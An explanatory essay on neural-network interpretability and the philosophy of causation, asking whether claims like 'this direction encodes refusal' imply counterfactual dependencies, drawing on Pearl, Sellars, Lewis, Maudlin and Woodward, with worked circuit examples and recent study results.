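# Can an AI system's internal states be described without their lawful dependencies?

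## What internal states are and what depends on what

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the form of the steps, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in them, often billions, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a network between input and output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this research is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

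Researchers often report that an internal state encodes something, such as that a reviewer is pleased or that two things are the same. On its face, this is a plain description, like saying which way a switch points. But even an exact record of every internal state of a network contains only what happened, not what would have happened if one of those states had been different. So it matters whether researchers who say "encodes" are only describing the record or are also claiming something about what would happen if the state were changed.

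### Layers, weights and activations

The network does this arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list, which goes to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations. Other numbers, called weights, determine how each layer computes its list. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations vary from input to input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a chain. If x is the input, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the functions that the layers compute with their weights, then a₀ = x, a₁ = f₁(a₀), a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on, and the activations of the last layer are the output. An internal state is a pattern in the activations. It can be as simple as one number being above zero, or it can involve a particular mixture of thousands of numbers.

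Language models work on tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a typical design in which each layer makes two additions to that list. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a second step transforms each token's list on its own. Because the layers add to the list instead of replacing it, a list captured halfway through mixes contributions from every earlier layer. LFM2-8B-A1B, an open model that appears in the experiments of *SLEM* (2026), has 8.3 billion weights, 24 layers and a running list of 2,048 numbers for each token. Capturing that list once per layer gives 49,152 numbers per token.

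To record a state, a researcher runs the network on an input and saves the activations. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at two points in each layer, which gave 64 lists of 4,096 numbers for each of 1,000 samples. Most positions in the list held strongly correlated values from one layer to the next. Recording typically produces facts like this one, about which values go together.

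To change a state, the researcher intervenes by stopping the computation partway, overwriting some activations with chosen values, and running the remaining layers on the altered numbers. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define an intervention for any system that consists of variables and a rule for computing each one. The intervention replaces the rules for the chosen variables with constants and leaves every other rule unchanged. Everything computed before the change stays as it was, and everything computed after it follows from the old rules and the new values.

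### What the weights settle

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute what each activation will be on any input, and what it would be after any intervention. Geiger and colleagues grant that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system. Here, a lawful dependency is a relation that would still hold if one side were changed, so it determines what would happen as well as what did. At the level of single numbers, a network's lawful dependencies are its weights and operations, all of which can be inspected.

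Knowing a network's weights does not answer the questions people ask about it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that has learned to judge whether things are the same, and notes that its weights give no insight into whether it follows the obvious step-by-step method. The paper compares the situation to a neuroscience in which scientists could record brain activity at any resolution and alter it with unlimited precision. Many authors have argued over the decades that even then, good explanations of thought would still be a long way off. People who study artificial networks already have this kind of access to the networks, limited only by computing power.

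The dispute about whether a description must include lawful dependencies concerns higher-level descriptions, such as "this state encodes sameness". Two people who agree about every weight in the network can still disagree about whether that description is true. Dependencies between single numbers are not in dispute, because the weights already specify them.

### The barometer and the storm

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. Some correlations support counterfactuals and some do not, and the standard illustration is a barometer. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), a fall in air pressure causes the mercury in a barometer to drop and, shortly afterwards, a storm to arrive. Someone who recorded all three would find that low pressure and low mercury each go with storms. Where the weather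 is regular enough, both correlations could be perfect.

The mercury level in a barometer is excellent evidence of a storm, but changing it does not affect the weather. If someone had lowered the mercury by hand on a fine day, the day would have stayed fine. The storm depends on the air pressure, and would not have happened if the pressure had stayed high.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out a notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(storm | mercury = low) is the probability of a storm given that someone observes low mercury in a barometer, and it is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm. P(storm | do(mercury = low)) is the probability given that someone sets the mercury low, and it equals the ordinary probability because the intervention cuts the link from pressure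 to mercury. But an experimenter who checks the air pressure first and then sets the mercury to match will still see the correlation, and may wrongly conclude that the mercury affects storms.

The same structure can occur inside a network. Suppose the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether a language model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the activations causing the refusal, but equally consistent with an earlier layer encoding some other concept that affects both. In the second case the activations, like a barometer, predict the outcome without causing it.

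### Three kinds of dependency

Much confusion about internal states comes from failing to distinguish dependencies that connect different things. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a hypothetical example that helps to separate them. A network steers a robot vacuum cleaner by taking in a camera image of the living room and sending commands to the motors. Somewhere in between, its activations hold the robot's position on a simplified floor plan.

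Some dependencies hold between states inside the network. If the position state were different, the motor commands would be too, even with the same camera image. A researcher can check this by overwriting activations, without touching the robot.

Another kind of dependency holds between a state and what it is about. If the robot were standing by the door instead of the sofa, its position state would be different. This dependency involves the world outside the network, which affects the state through the camera, so checking it requires varying the room or at least the image.

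Other dependencies hold between things in the domain itself. For example, if the robot rolled forward half a metre, it would hit the sofa. That is true of the room whether or not any network has learned it. Li and colleagues deliberately leave such dependencies out of their definition of a world model. In their sense, a network can have a world model if it represents the current state of the room, even if it can't work out what an action would do.

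In 2017 researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron (one position in the list of activations) that predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems at the time. This is good evidence that the neuron's state is linked to what it is about, the writer's mood, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network relies on the neuron to predict the next character. Li and colleagues mention later work that raised doubts about whether it does, with unclear results.

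### The equality circuit

These distinctions are easier to see in an example small enough to compute by hand than in a network with billions of weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard take their example from psychology. An experimenter shows the subject two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. The correct answer is yes for two triangles and two squares, and also for a triangle and a square shown with a circle and a star, because the objects in both of those pairs differ. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have so far shown no success.

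The obvious method has three steps: compare the first two objects, compare the last two, and compare the answers. As a circuit it has four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. Write same(x, y) for the function that gives 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they are not. The rules are:

- B1 = same(A1, A2)
- B2 = same(A3, A4)
- C = same(B1, B2)

Arrows run from inputs A1 and A2 to B1, from inputs A3 and A4 to B2, and from B1 and B2 to the output, C. There are no other arrows, so A3 can affect C only through B2. Researchers have found a trained network that implements this algorithm, but the circuit by itself is only a set of rules.

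Here are two inputs, followed by a run in which someone intervenes on B2.

| Run | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First input, B2 set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first input both pairs match, so B1 and B2 are both 1 and the output is 1. On the second input neither pair matches, so B1 and B2 are both 0. Because they are equal, the output is again 1, and the outputs alone would not distinguish the two cases.

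The last row uses the first input but holds B2 at 0. The inputs and B1 don't change, because no arrow runs from B2 to any of them. C is now same(1, 0), which is 0. This supports the counterfactual that if B2 had been 0 in the first run, the output would have been 0.

### What a table leaves open

Four inputs with two values each make sixteen possible input combinations. Running the circuit on all of them and recording all seven values each time would produce a complete table of what the circuit does when left alone. The table would not contain the run with B2 set to 0, because in that run A3 and A4 are equal while B2 is 0, and no ordinary input produces that combination. Seven two-valued variables allow 128 combinations. The table contains 16 of them, and the rules cover the other 112.

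Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a rewired circuit that shows why the rules can't be recovered from the table. One of its intermediate variables computes same(A1, A2), just as B1 does in the original circuit, but has no arrow to the output. The other computes the full answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies it. On each of the sixteen inputs, the first variable has the same value as B1 in the original circuit, and C has its usual value too. But if B1 is set to 0 on the first input, the original circuit's output changes from 1 to 0. If the matching variable in the rewired circuit is set to 0, the output stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on that variable.

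If B1 and B2 follow their original rules but have no arrows to C, and C computes its answer directly from the four inputs, all seven columns match the original in all sixteen rows. The two circuits still respond differently to every intervention on B1 alone or B2 alone.

*Causation and Manipulability* gives a version of the problem with ordinary equations, so it isn't limited to variables that are zero or one. In a simplified form, with no error terms and with numbers chosen for illustration, Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X. The pair "Y = 2X, Z = X + 3Y" and the pair "Y = 2X, Z = 7X" therefore fit exactly the same observations, and collecting more observations of the same sort can't distinguish them. If X is 1, for example, both give Y = 2 and Z = 7. But if Y is set to 0 while X stays at 1, the first pair gives Z = 1 and the second still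 gives Z = 7.

B1 depends on the first two inputs in the same way in both circuits, so changing A1 changes B1 in each. The circuits differ in whether anything inside them depends on B1. The description "B1 is the circuit's answer to whether the first pair matches" therefore sounds right for the original but doubtful for the rewired version, where nothing depends on B1, even though the recorded values are identical. A researcher with access to the circuits can quickly tell them apart by overwriting B1 and running the rest. It is less clear whether someone who has only the sixteen rows has described what B1 is or merely listed its values.

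## Does describing a state already involve laws?

Philosophers disputed this question long before anyone could overwrite an activation. In its general form, it asks whether a person can say what a thing is without taking any stand on what would happen in other circumstances. The sentence "this direction encodes refusal" is a convenient test case for the main answers. A direction is a fixed set of coefficients, one for each number in a language model's running list. Multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding up the results gives a single score:

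s = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

Here the a's are the activations and the v's are the coefficients. Suppose that, in some collection of prompts, the score is high on every prompt a chatbot refused and low on every prompt it answered. People agree on that correlation but disagree about what the word "encodes" adds to it.

### Describing and merely labelling

In *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and the Causal Modalities*, Wilfrid Sellars (1958) argued that describing something already involves laws. He held that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". A catalogue number, for example, identifies a museum specimen without describing it. Calling a lump "salt" gives a reason to expect it to dissolve in water and a reason not to call it chalk. Someone who applied the word to all the right lumps but drew no conclusions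 from it would only be labelling them.

For Sellars, a law is a licence to infer ("if anything were A, it would be B"), which he distinguished from one more fact to reason from. Suppose a sailor in 1500 finds that every floating needle stroked with a certain stone has pointed north. If he accepts this as a law, he can conclude that an unstroked needle would have pointed north if somebody had stroked it. "Everyone in that room is tall" may be just as true, but nobody concludes from it that a short man would have been tall if he had walked in. Adopting the licence also changes what the words mean. Once sailors rely on the needles, part of understanding "stroked with this stone" is knowing which way the needle will point.

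The argument can be set out in steps:

1. To describe a thing is to do more than attach a label to it.
2. A word does more than label only if applying it counts as a reason for or against other claims.
3. Nobody grasps such reasons without some sense of when they would hold and when they would fail, including in circumstances that never arise.
4. Statements of law express reasons that would hold in circumstances that never arise.
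5. So anyone who describes a thing already relies on relations of the kind that laws state.

A complete description may involve laws without mentioning them. Sellars accepted the ideal of a statement of everything that is the case, and thought that, as a matter of simple logic, it would contain no words like "must" or "necessarily". His claim about laws concerns what gives the other words in the statement their content. The sixteen-row table of the equality circuit also contains no "must" or "necessarily", but on his view an entry of 1 under B1 describes something only to a reader who knows what follows from B1 being 1.

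On this view, anyone who says that the direction encodes refusal has to accept some implications that go beyond the recorded prompts. One might be that a harmless version of a refused prompt would have scored lower. The argument doesn't settle which implications these are, and it doesn't show that "encodes" implies anything about what would happen if a researcher overwrote the direction.

### The know-how behind "would"

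The argument depends most on the step about circumstances that never arise, which Brandom (2006) defends at length in *Pragmatism, Inferentialism, and Modality in Sellars's Arguments against Empiricism*. Parrots can respond to green things as reliably as people do, but they lack the concept because they treat nothing as following from a thing's being green and nothing as evidence against it. People who have a concept can also tell which changes would undermine an inference. For example, a hungry lioness chasing an antelope would still chase it if it were Tuesday, or if a beetle on a distant tree had crawled a little higher, but not if her heart stopped. Understanding the words requires being able to make some such judgements, though not getting any particular case right.

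Brandom calls his conclusion the Kant-Sellars thesis about modality. Anyone who can use ordinary descriptive words already knows how to do everything needed to use words like "necessarily" and "would have", even if their language lacks those words. A review of *From Empiricism to Expressivism*, his book on Sellars, gives a blunter version of the thesis, that every empirical descriptive concept has modal consequences. In his teaching notes, Brandom adds that strict laws are only one rare form of the robustness he has in mind. The thesis can therefore apply to the refusal example, where nobody expects an exceptionless law linking a score to refusals.

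A probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, is like the parrot. It may output "refusal" very reliably, but the researcher who reports the result draws the inferences.

What speakers must know how to do is a separate question from what the world contains. Brandom himself notes that "pure copper necessarily conducts electricity" could be true even if nobody had ever inferred anything. His argument works against a sceptic who claims to understand "the cat is on the mat" but finds "the cat would leave if she saw a mouse" unintelligible. It is much weaker against someone who understands both sentences and thinks that facts about where the cat is are more basic than facts about what she would do.

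### Facts first, laws afterwards

That position goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In Goodman's (1983) retelling in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, when people often see one kind of event follow another, they form a habit of thinking of the second when they think of the first. Their idea of a necessary connection between the two comes from feeling the pull of that habit.

David Lewis gave the modern version. In a passage quoted in Loewer's *Humean Supervenience* (1996), he describes the world as nothing more than "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". Laws summarise the mosaic. The best true theories of the world balance brevity against informativeness, and the laws are the regularities that belong to all of the best ones. *Laws and Natural Properties* recommends this account partly because it applies the standards physicists use to decide which equations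 express laws. Lewis then uses the laws to explain counterfactuals. To work out what would have happened if someone had struck a match, he considers a world like ours up to about that moment, allows a small breach of law so that the match is struck, and assumes that events follow our laws from then on.

A follower of Lewis can accept everything Brandom says about competent speakers, because Lewis keeps laws and counterfactuals and derives them from the facts. Sellars's argument is a problem for people who want to do without them altogether.

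A summary of the equality circuit's sixteen rows can't distinguish the original circuit from the rewired one, because two short rules fit every row. "C is 1 when B1 and B2 agree" belongs to the original circuit, and "C is 1 when the four inputs contain an even number of 1s" belongs to the rewired one, in which C ignores B1 and B2. But the table is only a small part of Lewis's mosaic, which is the whole world. The mosaic also includes the wiring of each circuit and the behaviour of everything else made of similar parts, and those facts do distinguish the two circuits. A Humean therefore has no reason to treat a record of activations as a complete description of a network, because the weights and the hardware are particular facts too.

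On the Humean view, "this direction encodes refusal" summarises a pattern in all those facts. Anyone who says it is committed to the claim that the pattern belongs in a good summary of the network, and so to any counterfactuals that summary supports.

Jaeger (2002), in *Humean supervenience and best-system laws*, objects to imagining worlds where one of our laws is broken in a small way. She argues that the broken law would then fail to support certain counterfactuals. This objection matters little for networks, because overwriting an activation actually breaks one rule and leaves the others in force.

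### Which words carry over to new cases

The best summary of a set of facts depends on the words available for writing it. Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

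Goodman's solution was to appeal to entrenchment, since people have long used "green", but never "grue", to make predictions about new cases. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, replies that facts about which words are entrenched are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. As *Laws and Natural Properties* explains, Lewis instead supposed that a small number of "perfectly natural" properties mark the real divisions in nature, and he required laws to describe regularities in those properties. Without some such restriction, anyone could invent a predicate F that applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world, and "Everything is F" would then be the shortest and most informative theory.

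A researcher who names a direction faces the same choice of words. The recorded scores fit "refusal", but they also fit "refusal on the prompts tested so far, and a request for poetry on all others". Entrenchment is enough to dismiss the second label, but it doesn't help in choosing between "refusal", "harmful request" and "alarming vocabulary", which are all ordinary terms and may all fit the same prompts. The network may also use distinctions that match none of these terms. Joshi and colleagues point out that interpretability may find structure that people don't yet have a word for.

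So choosing a label is a prediction about new prompts. A mildly worded request for help with tax fraud would distinguish "harmful request" from "alarming vocabulary", and a harmful request that the model answers would distinguish it from "refusal". More prompts like the ones already tested would not help distinguish these labels.

### Laws as a basic part of the world

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, reverses Lewis's order. *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, written in 1989, argues that laws are a basic part of the world and do not reduce to anything else. In one argument against Lewis, Maudlin supposes that a law gives every coin flip an even chance of landing heads. Every flip could still land heads, although the probability of that in a hundred flips is only about one in 10³⁰. If it happened in some world, "every flip lands heads" would be simple,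 true and very informative, so Lewis would have to count it as a law, even though the law in that world is by assumption the one about even chances.

A Humean can reject the assumption and say that if every coin in a world lands heads, nothing makes it true that the chances were even. The argument then depends on whose intuitions are better. Scientific practice gives Maudlin some support, since physicists routinely separate laws from starting conditions. Newton's theory of gravitation allows a universe in which every star belongs to a pair because of how matter was first arranged. Maudlin thinks no astronomer would call that pairing a law.

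The separation also works well for networks, with the weights as the laws and the prompt as the starting condition. If every refused prompt in the collection happened to begin with "How do I", a direction that responds to those three words would score high on all of them. Its correlation with refusal would come from the choice of prompts, much as the pairing of the stars comes from the arrangement of matter. On Maudlin's view, someone who says that the direction encodes refusal is committed to the claim that the correlation comes from the weights, given ordinary prompts, and not from a coincidence in the collection.

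Maudlin accepts that a law might govern only one region of the universe, and that generalisations at some levels can be lawlike despite having exceptions. For example, he counts it as more or less lawlike that certain plants grow towards light, although they wouldn't if a nuclear explosion occurred nearby. Such generalisations depend on the underlying physics, just as any generalisation about refusal depends on the weights. His view leads to some scepticism, because two worlds could look the same in every respect and still have different laws.

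### Stability under some interventions

Counterfactuals raise a further problem about which facts to hold fixed. Consider Goodman's example of a dry match that nobody scratched and didn't light. If someone had scratched it, it would have lit. But a scratched match that fails to light must be damp. So if we hold fixed the fact that this match didn't light, it seems to follow that if someone had scratched it, it would have been damp. Goodman tried to specify which facts to hold fixed and found that he needed other counterfactuals to do so. Sellars replied that such statements concern what a thing does when acted upon in given conditions. Dryness is a condition, scratching is the action and lighting is the response, so there's no reason to hold the response fixed.

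Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, defines the action exactly. To find out whether Y depends on X, an experimenter has to change X in a way that affects Y, if at all, only through X, and that isn't correlated with Y's other causes. In a drug trial, telling patients which group they are in would violate the first requirement, since hope might help them recover whatever the drug does. Giving the drug to the healthier patients would violate the second. With a barometer, an experimenter could let a random number generator choose a high or low reading and then drive a nail through the dial to keep it there. After enough repetitions, the correlation between readings and storms would disappear.

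Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime. The generalisation would still hold if Mars changed position, but that isn't an intervention on the things it relates. The gas law PV = nRT is invariant. If a sealed container of fixed volume is heated from 300 to 360 kelvin, the pressure rises by 20 per cent, and if it had been heated to 450 kelvin, the pressure would have risen by 50 per cent. For Woodward, a generalisation explains an outcome by showing how the outcome would have differed if conditions had been different.

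A law doesn't always explain the cases it covers. It may well be a law that men who regularly take birth control pills don't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why Mr Jones isn't pregnant, since he wouldn't be pregnant without them either. An explanation also doesn't need a law without exceptions. Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation can explain what happens within some range even if it fails outside that range. Invariance is therefore a better standard than strict law for claims about a trained network, because researchers rarely expect a relation to hold for every possible input.

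Woodward also distinguishes two interpretations of "if the barometer were falling, a storm would occur". On the passive interpretation, the sentence is arguably true, because a falling barometer normally means that the air pressure is falling. On the active interpretation, where someone pushes the barometer's reading down, it is false. "If the score were high, the model would refuse" is ambiguous in the same way. A researcher who uses the direction to explain refusals is committed to the active interpretation over some range of prompts and scores. Joshi and colleagues say that a successful intervention supports the claim that changing the state changes refusals under the conditions tested. But it doesn't show that the state is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

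Woodward's definition of an intervention uses causal words, so it can't explain causation in non-causal terms. He accepts this, though a Humean would want such an explanation. The definition is still clear enough for testing a network, because a researcher can trace what else changes when they overwrite one of its internal states.

### Judging a description by its use

Some researchers would rather not argue about what "encodes" means. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent movement, pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers prefer improving results on measurable tasks to explaining how a model works. Joshi and colleagues trace this attitude to earlier philosophers, including John Dewey. On this view, "this direction encodes refusal" is a good description if it is useful, for example for flagging risky conversations.

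The barometer supports this reply. It is useful even though it has no effect on the weather, and a monitor that reads a refusal score could be useful in the same way. Requiring proof that the direction causes refusals would delay a working tool for no practical gain.

But a monitor is useful only if its score will keep predicting refusals on prompts that nobody has tried yet, and past successes don't guarantee that. Further training could break the connection, just as a nail through the dial breaks the barometer's. So the pragmatist does rely on a lawful dependency, though a modest one. The score and the refusals must continue to go together in the conditions where people will use the monitor. If the plan is to prevent harmful answers by raising the score, the active counterfactual must also be true.

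### Which disagreements matter in practice

Several of these disputes make no difference to someone studying a network. A follower of Lewis and a follower of Maudlin would overwrite the same activation, see the same output and accept the same counterfactual. Maudlin's worlds that look the same but have different laws also pose no practical problem, because researchers can read the weights and run the interventions. It also makes no difference whether a language could do without words like "would".

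The choice of word matters because it determines which new prompts would count against the claim. The range of prompts the claim covers matters too. Two researchers who both say "encodes refusal" may mean a few hundred English prompts or every prompt a user might write, and these claims need very different evidence. The most important disagreement is over whether "encodes" is also a claim about what the rest of the network does with the state. If it is, even perfect predictions of refusals from the activations can't establish it.

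It therefore helps to distinguish labelling, describing and explaining. Labelling gives a state a name based on recorded values, so "direction 12" would do as well as "refusal". Describing uses a word with implications beyond the record, so a new case can show that the speaker was wrong. Explaining an output by a state means saying that the output depends on the state, so that intervening on the state would change the output in a specified way over some range. Sellars thought describing and explaining were distinguishable but inseparable. That fits this division, since even a modest description relies on some dependency, though not necessarily the one that explains the output.

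Under this division, "B1 is 1 when the first pair matches" describes B1 even in the rewired equality circuit. The sixteen rows support what this statement implies about changes to A1, because whoever ran the circuit set the inputs, so each row records an intervention on them. "B1 is the circuit's answer about the first pair" also treats B1 as part of an explanation of the output, and none of the sixteen rows is evidence for or against that explanation.

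## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

A researcher who says that a direction encodes refusal could mean that its score predicts refusals, that changing the score changes refusals, or that one particular refusal happened because the score was high. An experiment can support one of these claims without bearing on the others, so careful researchers state which claim they are making before collecting evidence. The field has no settled way of doing this. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research on language models, reports that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and don't share theoretical foundations.

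### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl, who introduced the "do" notation for interventions, ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Associational questions, on the lowest rung, ask whether A goes with B. Interventional questions ask whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions, on the highest rung, ask whether B would have been different on a particular occasion if A had been different. Evidence that answers a question on one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher rung.

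Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal. In the table below, y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, h is the activations at some layer, and h′ is a value a researcher substitutes for h.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Does P(y given h) differ from P(y)? | Refusal is predictable from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
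| Interventional | Does P(y given do(h = h′)) differ from P(y)? | Changing this layer changes refusals under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. Would it have refused if h had been h′? | The change would have caused a refusal on that run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

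The counterfactual rung looks easy to reach in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one layer overwritten. Joshi and colleagues think it is harder than that. They imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have produced if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

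1. Abduction: infer from what happened any hidden factors that influenced this run.
2. Action: set layer 5 to its Colosseum value.
3. Prediction: work out the new output, holding the hidden factors at the values inferred.

Activation patching, which overwrites a state with the value it takes on a different input, performs only the action step. Joshi and colleagues conclude that most claims labeled "counterfactual" in interpretability are interventional.

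How much this matters depends on what is hidden. If a model always picks the most likely next word, the prompt and the weights determine the whole run, so there is nothing to infer and the rerun gives the counterfactual answer for those activations. But chatbots usually choose words partly at random. Suppose a model refuses some prompt with probability 0.3, and would refuse it with probability 0.6 after the change. In effect, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and refuses if the number is below the probability. If the model complied, the number was at least 0.3. The change would have caused a refusal on that run only if the number was also below 0.6, which is true of three in seven runs where the model complied. A researcher who saved the random number can tell whether this run was one of them, but one who knows only the two probabilities can't.

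Claims about meaning are harder to assess. For example, the claim "If the model had taken the request to be harmless, it would have answered" doesn't specify which activations count as taking a request to be harmless, and whether the claim is true may depend on which ones we choose.

### The quantity, the interventions and the rivals

Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it. In the equality circuit, the answer depends heavily on which estimand is chosen. One way to test whether the output C depends on B1 is to run all sixteen inputs with B1 set to 0, run them again with B1 set to 1, and compare how often C is 1. C is 1 on eight of the sixteen inputs both times, because C is 1 when B1 agrees with B2, and B2 is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half. By this measure B1 has no effect.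 But if the estimand is the share of inputs on which C changes when B1 changes, the answer is 100 per cent.

The average is misleading because the effect of B1 depends on the value of B2. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) finds a related problem in activation patching. Researchers use the method to estimate a component's natural indirect effect, roughly the part of the input's influence on the output that passes through that component. They treat the result as the component's share of responsibility for the behaviour. But the natural indirect effect also includes interaction effects, so it doesn't measure what the component does by itself.

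A study also has to specify which interventions count. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows an example from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. Nobody can answer "does obesity cause death?" without specifying how, and over what period, people's weight would change. Losing weight through exercise and losing it through illness could have opposite effects. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a component makes a model truthful might set the component's output to zero, or replace it with an average or with its output on another prompt, and the results may differ.

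The post concludes that every choice of causal variables is subjective, and that only people looking at examples can check it. This is a good reason to publish the choice, but it doesn't make the results subjective. Two people who agree on the component, the replacement value and the prompts will get the same outputs, even if they disagree about what "truthful" means.

Finally, a study should state which hypotheses its evidence can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues call a set of such hypotheses an equivalence class. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't show which one it is, but bringing a magnet near them will. The equivalence class therefore depends on which tests the researcher has run. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence determines its value, even when several hypotheses remain. For example, the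 equality circuit's sixteen rows determine what C is on each input, but not whether C would change with B1.

How small the class of possible descriptions needs to be depends on the purpose. A tool that only sorts prompts into two groups can work even if many descriptions of the activations remain possible. Editing one piece of knowledge without changing the rest requires picking out individual elements.

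### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

To estimate how common mismatches are, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They rated both the rung each claim's method can reach and the rung its wording suggests. Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 53.5 per cent had wording on a higher rung than their method can reach. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because they described the results of activation patching as "the circuit" for a task. About 12 per cent of all claims were two rungs too high, typically because they reported a probe's success as "encodes". Mismatches were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

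These figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main ratings with human oversight. When seven models, including that one, repeated the ratings from a fixed prompt, their estimates ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The scheme also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes".

The paper's rating guide puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist for researchers at the end gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. If specialists writing about this problem use the word in both senses, readers can't tell from the word alone which kind of claim they are reading.

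### Why more observations may not help

Passive observation can fail to separate two hypotheses, no matter how much data someone collects. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* and call the limit the observational floor.

Let P and P′ be two models of a system that both fit everything observed. Choose a set of interventions, and let R(P, P′) be the share of them on which P and P′ predict different results. A learner is any procedure, possibly a random one, that takes the observations and returns a model, Q. The true model, T, could be any model that fits the observations. The theorem is:

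max over T of E[R(Q, T)] ≥ ½ × max over P and P′ of R(P, P′)

Here E is the average over the learner's random choices. If two models agree on all the observations but differ on 40 per cent of the interventions, every learner has an expected error of at least 20 per cent on at least one of them.

The proof is short. The observations are the same whether P or P′ is true, so the learner has the same chance of returning any given Q in both cases. And whenever P and P′ disagree about an intervention, Q must disagree with at least one of them. Therefore:

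R(Q, P) + R(Q, P′) ≥ R(P, P′)

Two errors that add up to at least R(P, P′) can't both be less than half of it, and the same is true of their averages.

In the equality circuit, the floor on expected error is as high as it can be. The original and the version in which C ignores B1 and B2 have identical tables but disagree about the output whenever someone flips B1 alone. On those interventions R is 1, so any method of guessing the circuit from its table has an expected error of at least a half for one of the two. No method can therefore guarantee better than a coin toss, which has an expected error of exactly a half for both.

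The theorem concerns the worst case for learners that have only observations. Someone with good reason to expect one kind of wiring can assume it, and the theorem doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights or run interventions. More observations also help with combinations that are merely rare, but the floor remains because some combinations never occur.

### Coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues then designed a task in which some combinations never occur. Each image shows three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or more count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one, and the correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. In ordinary images, large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green. A network can therefore label all these images correctly from either the digits'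 shapes or their colors.

Editing an image can make the two rules give different labels. Suppose the pointer is a red 7, the left digit is a green 2 and the right digit is a red 9. Both rules select the 9 and give the label 1. If the 7 is recoloured green, the shape rule still selects the 9 and gives 1, but the colour rule now counts the pointer as small, so it selects the 2 and gives 0.

The team trained standard image-recognition networks on up to 60,000 ordinary images. The networks trained on 60,000 made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the team recoloured a single digit, or swapped it for one of the other size, the networks gave a different answer from the shape rule on 26 per cent of these edits. The colour rule differs from the shape rule equally often, and the team concluded that the networks had learned colour.

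The number of training images made almost no difference to this result. Disagreement was 27.4 per cent after 100 images and 26.5 per cent after 60,000. Variety mattered much more. With 60,000 images, disagreement fell to 13 per cent when one digit in a hundred had a random colour, and to 3 per cent when one in ten did.

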